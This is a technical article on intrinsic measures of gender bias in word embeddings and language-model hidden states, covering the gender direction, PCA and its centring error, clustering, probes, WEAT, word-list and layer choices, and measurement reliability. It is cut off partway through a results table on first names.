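# Measuring gender bias in language models from embedding geometry: principal components, the gender direction, clustering and classifiers

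## What the measures read, and two things they may mean by bias

Language models and earlier, simpler word-vector programs represent each word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Words used in similar ways get similar vectors, and the vectors also reflect gender. In many of these systems, "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he", and "architect" is closer to "he". Some measures of gender bias look for a direction that separates female words from male ones and score other words by their position along it. Others sort words into groups, inspect a word's neighbours, or train a classifier to tell male from female. These measures are intrinsic, meaning they use only a model's vectors. Extrinsic measures use what a model writes or decides in a task, such as whether it recommends an applicant for a job.

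All of these measures depend on distinguishing gender pairs from gender-neutral words. A gender pair is two words whose definitions differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father". A gender-neutral word, such as "nurse" or "engineer", has no gender in its definition, even if people stereotypically associate it with one. It is reasonable for a model to place "sister" closer to "woman" than to "man" because "sister" is female by definition, but the definition of "nurse" does not explain the same placement.

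### Embeddings and hidden states

An embedding is the vector that a model assigns to a word. In a static embedding, each word has one vector, regardless of the sentence it appears in. The program word2vec, published in 2013, learns static vectors by predicting a word from the words around it, or the surrounding words from the word. These vectors reflect more than raw counts. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) points out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", because writers tend to mention what is unusual, yet word2vec places "nurse" on the female side.

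A contextual embedding of a word depends on the sentence the word appears in. ELMo and BERT, two language models from 2018, produce such embeddings, and so does every current large language model. A model like BERT cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and starts from a static vector for each token. Each layer in a stack then replaces every token's vector with a new one that mixes in information from other tokens. The vector for a token at a given layer is called a hidden state, or in many papers an "activation". Such a model therefore has no single embedding of "nurse". Anyone measuring one has to choose the sentences, the layer and a way of combining the token vectors if the word spans several tokens.

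The information a word's hidden state can contain also depends on the type of model. BERT and ELMo use the text on both sides of a word, while chat models usually use only the text before it. In "The nurse said she was tired", the hidden state of "nurse" in such a chat model cannot contain information from "she".

### Dot product, cosine and projection

The dot product of two vectors multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds the results: u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ. The cosine divides the dot product by both vectors' lengths, cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point opposite ways. The projection of a vector on a direction is its dot product with a vector of length 1 along that direction. Its size is how far the vector extends along that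 line, and its sign is positive if the vector extends in the chosen direction and negative if it extends in the opposite one.

A made-up example in two dimensions shows how the three relate. Each word is a vector of length 1, with "she" at (0.6, 0.8), "he" at (−0.6, 0.8) and "nurse" at (0.28, 0.96). The cosine of "nurse" with "she" is 0.94 and with "he" 0.60. "Nurse" is fairly close to both because all three words refer to people. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore don't count the closeness of "nurse" to "woman" as bias in itself, only the difference between its distances to "woman" and "man". Subtracting "he" from "she" gives (1.2, 0), which scaled to length 1 is the direction g = (1, 0). The projection of "nurse" on g is 0.28, on the female side.

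In the same example, "engineer" is at (−0.28, −0.96). It is far from both pronouns: its cosine is −0.94 with "she" and −0.60 with "he". But its projection is −0.28, as far to the male side as "nurse" is to the female side. Projection ignores whatever a word shares with both pronouns and measures only how far it leans toward one of them. The sign is a convention, and papers that subtract "she" from "he" get positive numbers for male words.

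Embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and gender does not line up with any single one. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a Dutch BERT with 768 dimensions and tried to classify gendered words from single coordinates. The best coordinate alone gave about 77% accuracy. The accuracy of a classifier using all the coordinates barely changed when that one was removed, and stayed above 92%. Researchers therefore have to estimate the gender direction, the unit vector along which the members of gender pairs differ most consistently. Where one direction is not enough, several together span a gender subspace.

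### The tools

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variance, and so on. It also gives the share of the total variance that each of these directions, or components, explains. When the analysis is applied to the differences within gender pairs, the first component serves as the gender direction.

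k-means clustering splits vectors into k groups without seeing any labels. It places k centres, assigns every vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors and repeats until the groups stop changing. For gender, k is 2.

The k nearest neighbours of a word are the k words whose vectors lie closest to its own, by cosine or by distance. Finding them requires no training, and the analyst chooses only k and the list of candidate words.

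A support vector machine learns from labelled examples the boundary that leaves the widest possible margin between two classes. The linear version draws a flat boundary, and the direction perpendicular to it can serve as the gender direction. Klein and colleagues obtained theirs this way. With a radial basis function kernel, the machine measures the similarity of two vectors x and y as exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which decreases with distance, and the boundary can curve. If a curved boundary separates the classes successfully, this shows that the vectors contain information about gender, but it doesn't show that gender lies along a line.

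A probe is a classifier trained on a model's vectors to predict some property. *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025) spells out the usual reasoning that if a simple probe succeeds, the information is present and easy to extract at that point in the model. Many papers score probes by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

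The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) needs no gender direction. Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan adapted it in 2017 from a psychological test of implicit associations. It compares two sets of target words, such as career words and family words. Each target word's score is its average cosine with one set of attribute words, such as male names, minus its average cosine with another, such as female names. The effect size d is the difference between the two target sets' average scores, measured in standard deviations. A permutation test reshuffles the target words between the sets to estimate how often a difference at least as large would occur by chance.

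### Stereotype and encoded information

Papers in this field use "bias" for two different claims. The first is that a gender-neutral word carries a stereotype, meaning that its vector leans towards one gender. For example, "nurse" falls on the female side although its definition has nothing to do with gender. The second is that gender can be recovered from the vectors alone. This encoded information may be harmless or even necessary.

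The sentence "She is a nurse" states the nurse's gender, and a contextual model that processes it properly should encode that gender in the hidden state of "nurse". Translation depends on such information. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Gaut and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "I am happy", where French uses "heureux" or "heureuse" depending on the speaker's gender, and reports that marking the speaker's gender in the input improved French translations for female speakers.

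Suppose that one model gives "nurse" a projection of +0.3 in "She is a nurse", −0.3 in "He is a nurse" and 0 in "The nurse arrived". A probe separates the "she" and "he" sentences without error, and there is no stereotype at all. A second model gives +0.5, −0.1 and +0.2. The gap between the pronoun sentences is the same 0.6, and a probe trained on them does equally well. But this model tilts "nurse" towards female by 0.2 when the sentence says nothing about gender. Perfect accuracy on pronoun sentences cannot tell the two models apart; the unmarked sentence can. (With hidden states, even the 0 needs care, because the origin of the space need not be the neutral point. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, subtract the average activation of neutral inputs for this reason.)

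Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, measured both quantities in six models (four sizes of GPT-2, BERT and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct). They trained linear probes on sentence pairs that differ only in a gender marker, such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". The AUC was 1.000 in every model, which shows that the models encode the marker, as expected. Hai and Li then applied the same probes to 160 sentences about occupations with no gender marker, and tested whether the scores matched the occupations' stereotypes. The AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.87, and was highest for Qwen. This is evidence of stereotype, since only the occupation could move a gender probe's score in either direction in those sentences. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the number of sentences suggests, because all 160 come from sixteen occupations.

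Weaker gender cues are harder to detect in a model's representations. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), a probe predicted the gender of the name at the end of a message with 71.7% accuracy at its best layer. A low score on this kind of probe may reflect a weak cue as much as a fair model.

The two can also conflict. Klein and colleagues gave their Dutch model sentences such as "The woman is a plumber" and checked whether the vector for the occupation fell on the side of that person's gender. It did in 82.5% of sentences that fit the stereotype and 43.7% of those that went against it. For women in stereotypically male jobs with an unmarked Dutch noun, the figure was 9%. Here the vectors held too little of the wanted information, because the noun's association outweighed the gender stated in the sentence. The model was small, trained on about 26 million words from books, and Dutch uses historically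 male nouns as generic ones, so the 9% should not be assumed to hold for large English models. Occupations do affect the vectors for people in those models, though. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) found that the word "nurse" in the context shifts the hidden state of a first name towards the female side.

Neither claim is about harm. Cyberey and colleagues note that gender differences in a model's representations may or may not lead to bad outcomes, depending on the context. Unbiased outputs are also not reliable evidence of unbiased representations. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) projected hidden states on a direction for a user's expertise and found that stated demographic attributes changed this projection in cases where the reading level of the model's answers stayed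 the same.

### The five measures

| Measure | Question it answers | Input | Output | Value under chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct bias | How far do gender-neutral words lean along the gender direction, to either side? | Vectors of gender-neutral words; a gender direction | Average absolute cosine, 0 to 1 | About 0.8/√d in d dimensions |
| Variance explained by the first component | Do gender pairs differ along one common line? | Difference vectors of n gender pairs | Share of variance | Somewhat above 1/n |
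| Cluster accuracy | Do male- and female-labelled words form separate groups on their own? | Vectors of labelled words | Share of words whose cluster matches their label | 50% or just above, for equal classes |
| Neighbour bias | Which gender's words surround a given word? | The word's vector; vectors of labelled words; k | Share of male-labelled (or female-labelled) words among the k nearest | That gender's share of the whole list |
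| Classifier accuracy | Can a trained rule predict the gender label of vectors it has not seen? | Labelled vectors, split into training and test sets | Share correct, or AUC | 50% for equal classes; AUC 0.5 |

Direct bias averages absolute values, so even vectors that point in random directions score above zero, at about 0.046 in 300 dimensions and 0.11 in 50. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) computes direct bias on 50-dimensional word2vec vectors trained on text that language models wrote, so its scores can't be compared with those from a 300-dimensional embedding without adjusting for the difference in chance values. For ten random difference vectors in 300 dimensions, the first principal component explains between 10% and 14% of the variance. Chance accuracy for clustering is slightly above 50%, averaging about 51% for 1,000 words, because k-means does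 not label its groups and the analyst uses whichever matching fits better. Real embeddings are not spread evenly in all directions, so random words from the same model make a better baseline than random numbers.

The variance explained by the first component is measured on words like "she" and "he", which differ in gender by definition, so a model free of stereotypes could score high on it. Direct bias measures stereotype, provided that the sentences contain no other gender cue. The meaning of cluster, neighbour and classifier scores depends on where the labels come from. A high score shows that the vectors encode gender information if "male" means that the sentence contained "he", and that a stereotype has shaped the vectors if "male" means that a gender-neutral word has a male stereotype.

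### From word2vec to large language models

Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced the gender direction and direct bias in 2016 for word2vec, together with a debiasing method that changes the vectors to reduce the measured bias. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) used clusters, neighbours and a classifier to show that such debiasing leaves much of the gender information in place. Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas (2019) applied the whole set of measures to ELMo in *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*. The measures have changed little since, but researchers now apply them to newer models. An and colleagues ran the 2016 procedure on the hidden states of four language models with between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters, and the first component explained 32% to 42% of the variance. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026)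 applies WEAT to job advertisements in the embedding models of the Gemma and Qwen3 families and finds effect sizes of 1.01 to 1.45. The same paper examines hiring decisions made by separate chat models, so the scores are consistent with those models' biased decisions but cannot explain them.

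## Choosing word lists and extracting the vectors

All of these measures start from word lists. Estimating a gender direction requires gender pairs. Direct bias also requires gender-neutral target words, usually occupations. Clustering, neighbour counts and classifiers need a longer list of words, each labelled male or female. With a static embedding, the analyst looks up the words' vectors in a table. With a contextual model, the result also depends on which sentences and layer the analyst chooses.

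### Gender pairs

Many studies reuse the ten word pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues chose in 2016. To check the pairs, they asked crowd workers for words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress" and "menswear", and for words that fit a gender stereotype, such as "sewing" and "football". They kept the 50 female and 50 male words of each kind that workers suggested most often. For each pair, a word counted as correctly classified if its vector was closer to the pair's word of the same gender.

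| Pair | Correct on definitional words | Correct on stereotype words |
|---|---|---|
| she–he | 92% | 89% |
| her–his | 84% | 87% |
| woman–man | 90% | 83% |
| Mary–John | 75% | 87% |
| herself–himself | 93% | 89% |
| daughter–son | 93% | 91% |
| mother–father | 91% | 85% |
| gal–guy | 85% | 85% |
| girl–boy | 90% | 86% |
| female–male | 84% | 75% |

Mary–John has the lowest score on definitional words. Names carry information besides gender, such as the age and origin of the people who bear them. In *Bad Seeds*, a study of the word lists used to measure bias, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) add that many name lists come from US government statistics and that the names are often missing from the text under study. They also cite Sedoc and Ungar, who found that names and pronouns can give different subspaces and that a subspace meant for gender sometimes captures age. An and colleagues dropped Mary–John,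 leaving nine pairs, because they planned to measure first names and a direction built partly from names might have fitted names too well.

Words with several meanings cause a different problem. "Man" can also be an exclamation, a word for people in general or a verb, as in "man the station". "Grandfather" is a verb in "grandfather a regulation", a use that "grandmother" doesn't share. A static vector blends all the uses of a word, so the difference between "woman" and "man" contains more than gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues favoured "she" and "he" for single-pair tests because both are frequent and have few other senses. In word2vec, even "male" falls on the female side of the gender direction, as "female" does, perhaps because writers use "male" in phrases such as "male nurse".

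How the words are paired also matters. Antoniak and Mimno trained word2vec on New York Times articles and ran a principal component analysis on the ten pairs, first intact and then with the partners shuffled. The first component dominated only when the pairs were intact. The difference between "mother" and "father" is mostly gender, because the shared meaning of parenthood cancels out, while the difference between "mother" and "himself" also reflects what distinguishes a noun for a parent from a pronoun.

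### Target words and labelled words

Bolukbasi and colleagues used 327 occupations as targets because occupations are easy to interpret and often attract gender stereotypes. The target list must not contain words that state a gender, such as "businesswoman". Words like "beard" and "uterus" are easier to miss because they are arguably gendered by definition but have no counterpart of the other gender. They cannot be used in the gender pairs, and if they were included as targets, their gender associations would be counted as stereotypes. Antoniak and Mimno found errors of this kind in published lists, including a list for domestic work that contains "mom" and "mum", which guarantees a female association. The reverse error is to include stereotypes among the words that define gender. One published set of female words includes "nanny", "librarians" and "socialite", so scoring "nurse" against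 it would partly compare one stereotype with another.

For clustering and classification, Basta and colleagues reused two lists from Gonen and Goldberg, one with 500 male and 500 female words and one with 2,500 of each. The words are labeled by their projections on a gender direction in a static embedding. "Bridal" and "diet" count as female, and "cigar" and "teammates" as male. Because this selects words that are far apart in that embedding, clustering them in the same embedding gives high accuracy partly because of the selection. On ELMo, the accuracy shows how closely ELMo's vectors agree with the older embedding. Labels that don't come from an embedding avoid this problem. Bolukbasi and colleagues had ten crowd workers rate each occupation as male, female or neutral by stereotype, and An and colleagues used the share of women among real biographies in 28 occupations.

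### From sentences to vectors

To get vectors for the nine gender pairs from a current model, An and colleagues started with 3,000 sentences from English Wikipedia for each of the eighteen words. They then made a second version of each sentence by swapping the gendered word for its partner, so "She won the race" also became "He won the race". This gave each word 6,000 contexts, half from its own sentences and half from its partner's, for a total of 108,000 sentences to run through each model.

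Swapping the pronouns controls for differences in topic between texts about women and texts about men. Bolukbasi and colleagues cite a study in which "baseball" was more common in Wikipedia articles about men, and "husband" in articles about women. Suppose that a sporting context adds 0.5 to one coordinate of a pronoun's hidden state, and that 40% of the "he" sentences but only 10% of the "she" sentences are about sport. Without swapping, sport adds 0.20 to the average for "he" and 0.05 to the average for "she", so the difference between the averages mixes sport with gender. With swapping, both pronouns appear in the same 6,000 sentences, a quarter of them about sport, so sport adds 0.125 to both averages and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

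Swapping gendered words can also introduce errors. "Her" corresponds to "his" in "her car" but to "him" in "I saw her", so always replacing it with "his" produces ungrammatical sentences. Swapping "man" for "woman" fails when "man" is a verb, turning "They man the station" into "They woman the station". If the analyst changes only one word, "She called her husband" becomes "He called her husband", which still contains a female pronoun.

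Next, the analyst runs each sentence through the model and takes the hidden state of the gendered word at the chosen layer. The four models in this study compute a word's hidden state from only that word and the words before it, so a thousand sentences that begin with "She" all produce the same vector for "She". To get varied vectors, the analyst needs sentences where the gendered word comes later.

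Models often split a word into pieces, such as "homemaker" into "home" and "maker". An and colleagues average the hidden states of the m pieces, w = (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₘ)/m, and if a word occurs several times in a sentence, they also average over its occurrences. In a model that uses only the text to the left, the state of "home" contains nothing from "maker", so half of the average represents "home" rather than "homemaker". Using only the last piece's state avoids this. Neither choice makes long and short words fully comparable, and An and colleagues note earlier evidence that the number of pieces in a name affects how models treat it. Basta and colleagues chose ELMo over BERT because ELMo gives one vector per word.

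Then the analyst either averages over sentences or keeps each occurrence separate. An and colleagues averaged all 6,000 contexts, which leaves one vector per word and removes most of what is particular to any sentence. If the sentences are independent, random variation shrinks by a factor of √6,000, or about 77. Basta and colleagues instead took the difference within each sentence pair and ran the principal component analysis on those differences. This keeps more sentence noise, which lowers the share of variance that the first component explains, so shares from the two methods are not comparable.

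Averaging a word's vectors across sentences can also hide gender associations that vary with context. A target word that projects to +0.3 in half its sentences and −0.3 in the other half averages 0, the same as a word that projects to 0 in every sentence. Clustering still requires a single vector per word, though, since each word can belong to only one group. Basta and colleagues picked one random sentence per word and repeated the experiment ten times with new sentences, which also showed how much the choice of sentence mattered.

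The sentences used for target words also need filtering, because the effect of a nearby "she" on the vector for "nurse" would otherwise be counted as stereotype. Basta and colleagues dropped every sentence in which an occupation appeared with a word from the gender pairs. A filter built only from the ten pairs is too narrow, because it lets through "him", "wife", "Mr" and every first name except Mary and John.

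The remaining sentences still differ by occupation, because those about nurses mention hospitals and those about architects mention building sites. An and colleagues dealt with the equivalent problem for first names by inserting each of 470 names into the same 240 Wikipedia sentences, which were originally about people with 24 different names. The same method works for occupations, though some of the resulting sentences will be odd.

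### The choice of layer

Two studies give opposite advice about which layer to use. Hai and Li probed every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT for gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence contained an explicit marker such as "man" or "woman", the probes reached an AUC of about 1 at every layer. They then used samples of 300 sentences in which only 30% had a marker and the rest had random labels. In this harder test, the last layer was never the best. It trailed the best layer by 0.9 to 6.0 points of AUC, and the best layer was layer 1 or 2 in five of the eight combinations of model and attribute.

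Cyberey and colleagues found that later layers worked better in all eight chat models they tested, which had 1.8 to 13 billion parameters. Their prompts contained a sentence about a person and asked for the person's gender. In half the sentences they had replaced the explicitly gendered words with neutral ones, so the model had to infer gender from cues such as stereotypical adjectives. They measured how well a layer worked by correlating the projection on a gender direction with the model's answer, taken as the probability of female words minus that of male words. The layers they selected include layer 25 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 37 of 40 in Llama-2-13B, and their correlations ranged from 0.85 to 0.98 across the eight models.

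Both results can hold because the studies took vectors from different places. Hai and Li averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in a sentence. That average includes the gender marker, and "man" and "woman" have different vectors even before the first layer. Later layers mix in other information, which can blur the difference. Cyberey and colleagues used only the last token of the prompt, after an opening such as "The gender mentioned is". The word "is" starts with the same vector whatever the sentence says about the person, so information about gender can reach it only through the layers. The model computes its answer from the last hidden states of this token.

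Neither study measured the hidden state of an occupation word, which is what direct bias needs. Part of the stereotype of "nurse" may already be in its starting vector, and part may build up from context, so there is no reason to expect one layer to be best for every purpose. Scanning all the layers takes little extra compute, because a single run of a sentence produces the hidden states at every layer. But choosing the layer with the highest bias score and reporting only that score would exaggerate the bias. It is safer to choose the layer by how well it separates the gender pairs and then score the occupations, or to report all layers. Cosines are better than raw projections for comparing layers, because vectors in many models get longer with depth.

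### How far the scores move with the inputs

Most of the evidence on reliability comes from static embeddings. In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) scored 320 occupations in word2vec with each of ten gender pairs separately. They used each pair's scores to label every occupation male or female, then measured agreement between the pairs' labels with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.45 when the score was the difference between a word's cosines with the two members of the pair, 0.42 when it was the word's projection on the line between them, and 0.29 when it was based on a count of male and female words among the 100 nearest neighbours. For example, "surgeon" projected to the male side with she–he and to the female side with woman–man.

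Some of these flips mean little, since an occupation with a score close to zero changes sign after a tiny shift. But depending on the scoring method, between 66% and 71% of changes of word pair moved an occupation's score by more than one standard deviation of the scores across the vocabulary. The form of the word also affected the results. By the cosine score with she–he, "surgeon" was male and "surgeons" female. Results for gal–guy and the capitalised Gal–Guy showed almost no agreement (a kappa of 0.03).

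Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) report more favourable results in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*. They trained two static-embedding programs, word2vec and GloVe, on three collections of text, 32 times each with different random seeds. They then scored words using 23 gender pairs and the same three scoring methods, and assessed three kinds of reliability.

Test-retest reliability is the agreement between embeddings that differ only in their seed. The intraclass correlation was above 0.6 for most words. It estimates the share of the variation in a word's scores that comes from the gender pair rather than from the seed or noise. For most words, then, retraining changed the score less than changing the pair did, which fits the findings of Zhang and colleagues. Rare words and plural pairs such as boys–girls were less reliable than frequent words and singular pairs.

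Consistency across the three scoring rules was low for most words and gender pairs. The scores still correlated at 0.84 to 0.92 between rules, so the rules probably rank words in a similar order. Consistency is a stricter measure of agreement, based on whether a word's three scores rise and fall together when the gender pair changes.

Internal consistency, the agreement among the gender pairs, was mostly acceptable, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.7. Alpha rises with the number of pairs, so this result need not contradict Zhang and colleagues. If n pairs give scores with equal variance and an average correlation r, then alpha = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). With 23 pairs, an average correlation of only 0.09 is enough for an alpha of 0.7. With ten pairs, the same correlation gives 0.5. Single pairs can disagree badly while the average over many pairs is fairly stable, which is a good reason to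 use many pairs rather than rely on one.

A stable average doesn't guarantee that two reasonable lists will lead to the same conclusion. Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 word sets from 18 well-known papers, seven of which had reused sets from earlier work. In one test, they trained embeddings on reviews of romance novels and on reviews of history and biography, then used several published sets of female words to compare how strongly each genre's reviews associated women with unpleasant words. The two genres looked alike with some sets and clearly different with others, which a researcher who tried only one set would not have noticed. Antoniak and Mimno recommend comparing alternative sets, checking the frequency and part of speech of the words, and publishing the full lists with the reasons for choosing them.

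No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated these tests on the hidden states of large language models. Almost no one could retrain such a model 32 times, but the word pairs, sentences and layers are easy to vary. Existing evidence suggests that these choices matter. Basta and colleagues ran their ELMo tests ten times with new random sentences. Cluster accuracy stayed between 69.1% and 71.3%, but a correlation based on nearest neighbours ranged from 0.80 to 0.96. Hai and Li compared template sentences with freer paraphrases written by a language model. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the distance between the male and female groups, in units of the spread within them, fell from 8.3 with templates to 2.8 with paraphrases. The probe's AUC fell only from 1.000 to 0.984.

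Recent reliability tests on large models examine the models' answers instead. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gave models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. Most models were acceptably consistent when the wording changed, but many changed their answers when the order of the options was reversed. *SPAGBias* (2026), which measures the genders that models associate with different kinds of places, found that prompt wording affected the scores, while temperature (the randomness of the output) and model size made little difference. Averaging over five prompts made the scores more stable. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) varies how clearly a prompt signals that gender is at issue. This is relevant to hidden states too, because Cyberey and colleagues ask for a person's gender outright, and a model may represent gender differently when the prompt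 doesn't ask about it.

### Who can take these measurements

Researchers can extract hidden states only if they can run the model on their own machines or have internal access to it, as companies do with their closed commercial models. Independent researchers are therefore limited to models with public weights. They can study only the outputs of closed models, as *SPAGBias* does with GPT-4.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle than access. Hai and Li ran 5,440 prompts through six models, and their study took about ten minutes on a graphics card plus several hours on ordinary processors. Larger experiments need more computing power. An and colleagues used over 12 million prompts, most of them to test how the models predict occupations, and lacked the resources to test models with more than 8 billion parameters. They leave open whether their results hold for larger models. The newest models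 in these three studies date from 2024, and Hai and Li scanned the layers of only GPT-2 Small (2019) and BERT (2018).

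## Finding the gender direction

The usual way to find a gender direction is still the procedure from Bolukbasi et al. (2016), which takes a list of gender pairs and returns one unit vector, g. Below, fᵢ and mᵢ are the vectors of the female and male words in pair i, and dᵢ = fᵢ − mᵢ.

### The algorithm

1. Scale every word vector to length 1.
2. For each pair, compute the midpoint μᵢ = (fᵢ + mᵢ)/2 and subtract it from both words. The female word becomes dᵢ/2 and the male word −dᵢ/2. Whatever the two words have in common, such as being pronouns or parents, disappears with the midpoint.
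3. Form the covariance matrix, which records how any two coordinates vary together: C = ½ Σ [(fᵢ − μᵢ)(fᵢ − μᵢ)ᵀ + (mᵢ − μᵢ)(mᵢ − μᵢ)ᵀ]. Substituting from step 2 reduces this to C = ¼ Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ.
4. Take the top principal component, which is the eigenvector of C with the largest eigenvalue. In other words, g is the unit vector for which the squared projections (g · dᵢ)², added up over all pairs, are largest.
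5. Fix the sign. If g maximises that sum, so does −g, and it is an accident of the arithmetic which of the two a program returns. Compute g · (she − he) and flip g if the result is negative, so that positive scores mean female. Without this step, every score can change sign from one layer or one run to the next.

For a gender subspace, the analyst keeps the top k eigenvectors instead of one.

With only one pair, the procedure returns that pair's difference, scaled to length 1. Bolukbasi and colleagues pooled ten pairs because the differences are not parallel in practice. Some words have other meanings, each pair has its own associations, and word counts in any finite text are partly random. Suppose every difference consists of a common gender part of length 1 and an unrelated part, also of length 1, that points in a different direction for each pair. A single difference then has a cosine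 of 0.71 with the true direction. Averaging ten pairs keeps the common part and shrinks the unrelated part to length 1/√10, which raises the cosine to 0.95.

Pooling word pairs doesn't remove errors that the pairs share. If the male word is more frequent in nearly every pair, any effect of frequency on the vectors will end up in the gender direction g.

### The centring error

PCA software normally starts by subtracting the mean of its input. This has no effect on the vectors from step 2, because dᵢ/2 and −dᵢ/2 cancel and the mean is already zero. *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* (Vargas and Cotterell, 2020) proved this, so the 2016 procedure is ordinary PCA on the midpoint-centred vectors. If an analyst instead gives the software only the differences, all taken in the same order, subtracting the mean removes the average female-minus-male difference, which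 is what the analyst is looking for.

Three word pairs in two dimensions could have the differences (2, 0.3), (2, −0.3) and (2, 0). All three point almost along (1, 0), so that is the gender direction. Subtracting their mean, (2, 0), leaves (0, 0.3), (0, −0.3) and (0, 0). The first principal component is then (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the gender direction.

Midpoint centring gives six vectors instead: ±(1, 0.15), ±(1, −0.15) and ±(1, 0). The squares of their first coordinates add up to 6, the squares of their second coordinates add up to 0.09, and the cross products cancel. PCA therefore returns (1, 0), which explains 6/6.09 = 98.5% of the variance. The wrong direction explains 100%, so the error can't be detected from the explained variance.

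The sum Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ equals n d̄d̄ᵀ + Σ (dᵢ − d̄)(dᵢ − d̄)ᵀ, where d̄ is the average of the differences dᵢ. The term n d̄d̄ᵀ captures what the pairs share, and the remaining sum captures how they differ. Centring the differences removes n d̄d̄ᵀ.

The effect of this error depends on the word list, so code that worked on one list may fail on another. If some pairs differ much more strongly in gender than others, centring does not remove that variation, and PCA may still find the right direction. A list that mixes female-first and male-first pairs can also hide the error. If the analyst had entered the second pair above as male minus female, (−2, 0.3), the same faulty code would have returned about (1, −0.04).

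To avoid the error, the analyst can use the midpoint-centred vectors, enter each difference twice with opposite signs, or compute the eigenvectors of Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ directly. The analyst can then check the result by computing the cosine between g and d̄, which in the example is 1 for the correct calculation and 0 for the faulty one.

The wording of the 2016 paper can lead readers to make this mistake. Its main text describes computing principal components of the "ten gender pair difference vectors", but its formal algorithm subtracts midpoints. According to a comment in the source code of Responsibly, an open-source Python library that reimplements the method, the paper's original code also subtracts midpoints. Responsibly and WEFE, another library for measuring bias in embeddings, do the same. An and colleagues include the midpoint in their formula.

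Some recent descriptions are less safe to follow. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) describes taking differences such as "He is" minus "She is" in ten language models and applying PCA to them. Anyone who follows that description using standard software will centre the differences.

The error has occurred in repeng, a library that extracts directions from hidden states to steer a model's output. In *Two bugs in repeng*, the blogger bamdad paired one fixed prompt about oceans with a varying list of baseline words and ran the library's PCA on the differences. At every layer, the result had a cosine of 1.000 (ignoring sign) with the top component of the baseline words alone, so the prompt about oceans had no influence on it. Directions from two halves of the data agreed poorly, at about 0.1 to 0.4, compared with 0.98 for a simple difference of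 means. The post makes no claim about the library's normal use, in which both sides of a pair vary, as they do in gender pairs.

The same post reports that the library used randomised PCA without a fixed seed. For weak concepts, directions from repeated runs on identical data had cosines as low as 0.52 with each other. Choosing the exact PCA algorithm solves this.

### What explained variance shows

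In word2vec, the first component of the ten pair differences explained most of the variance, which Bolukbasi and colleagues took as a sign that one direction captures gender. That share needs a baseline for comparison, because some decline from one component to the next is inevitable. Ten difference vectors give at most ten components, whose shares add up to 100%. For ten random unit vectors in 300 dimensions, the shares fall from about 13% for the first component to about 7% for the last.

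An and colleagues used ten pairs of random words from Llama-3.1-8B as a more realistic baseline, and the share of variance explained by each successive component again fell gradually. With their nine gender pairs, the first component explained 32% to 42% of the variance in the four models, well above the roughly 12% that random vectors would give.

The share of variance explained by the first component measures how well the pairs agree. If all n pair differences have the same length and any two of them have cosine ρ, this share is 1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ. With nine pairs, shares of 32% and 42% correspond to ρ of roughly 0.24 and 0.35. Real pairs are less uniform, so these figures are approximate, but they suggest that two typical pair differences are 70 degrees or more apart. This is a good reason to pool the pairs, because at ρ = 0.3 a single difference has a cosine of 0.55 with the common direction,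 while the average of nine has a cosine of 0.89.

The share also depends on the number of pairs in the list. At the same ρ of 0.3, the first component explains 53% with three pairs, 37% with ten and 33% with 23. The Responsibly library stops with an error if the share is below 50%. None of the four language models would pass this limit, nor would the static embeddings in which Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, found a share of about 48%. A fixed limit makes little sense because a shorter list can pass it even if its pairs agree no better. It is more informative to compare the share with the result for the same number of random pairs from the same model.

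A first principal component that explains a large share of the variance is not evidence of stereotype, and it may reflect something other than gender, such as word frequency. To test whether it captures gender, the analyst needs words that were not used to find it.

### Testing the direction on first names

An and colleagues tested their directions on the 470 first names they had left out of the gender pairs. They labelled each name female or male according to the gender of most people with that name in US Social Security records. They then trained a classifier on 70% of the names and measured its accuracy on the other 30%, averaging over five random splits. The classifier received either the name's full vector or only the vector's dot product with one direction. If g captures what the model encodes about the gender of names, a classifier given only the dot product with g should be almost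 as accurate as one given the full vector.

| Model | Full vector | First component | Second component | Average of both components | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5% | 75.2% | 50.8% | 64.0% | 47.1% |
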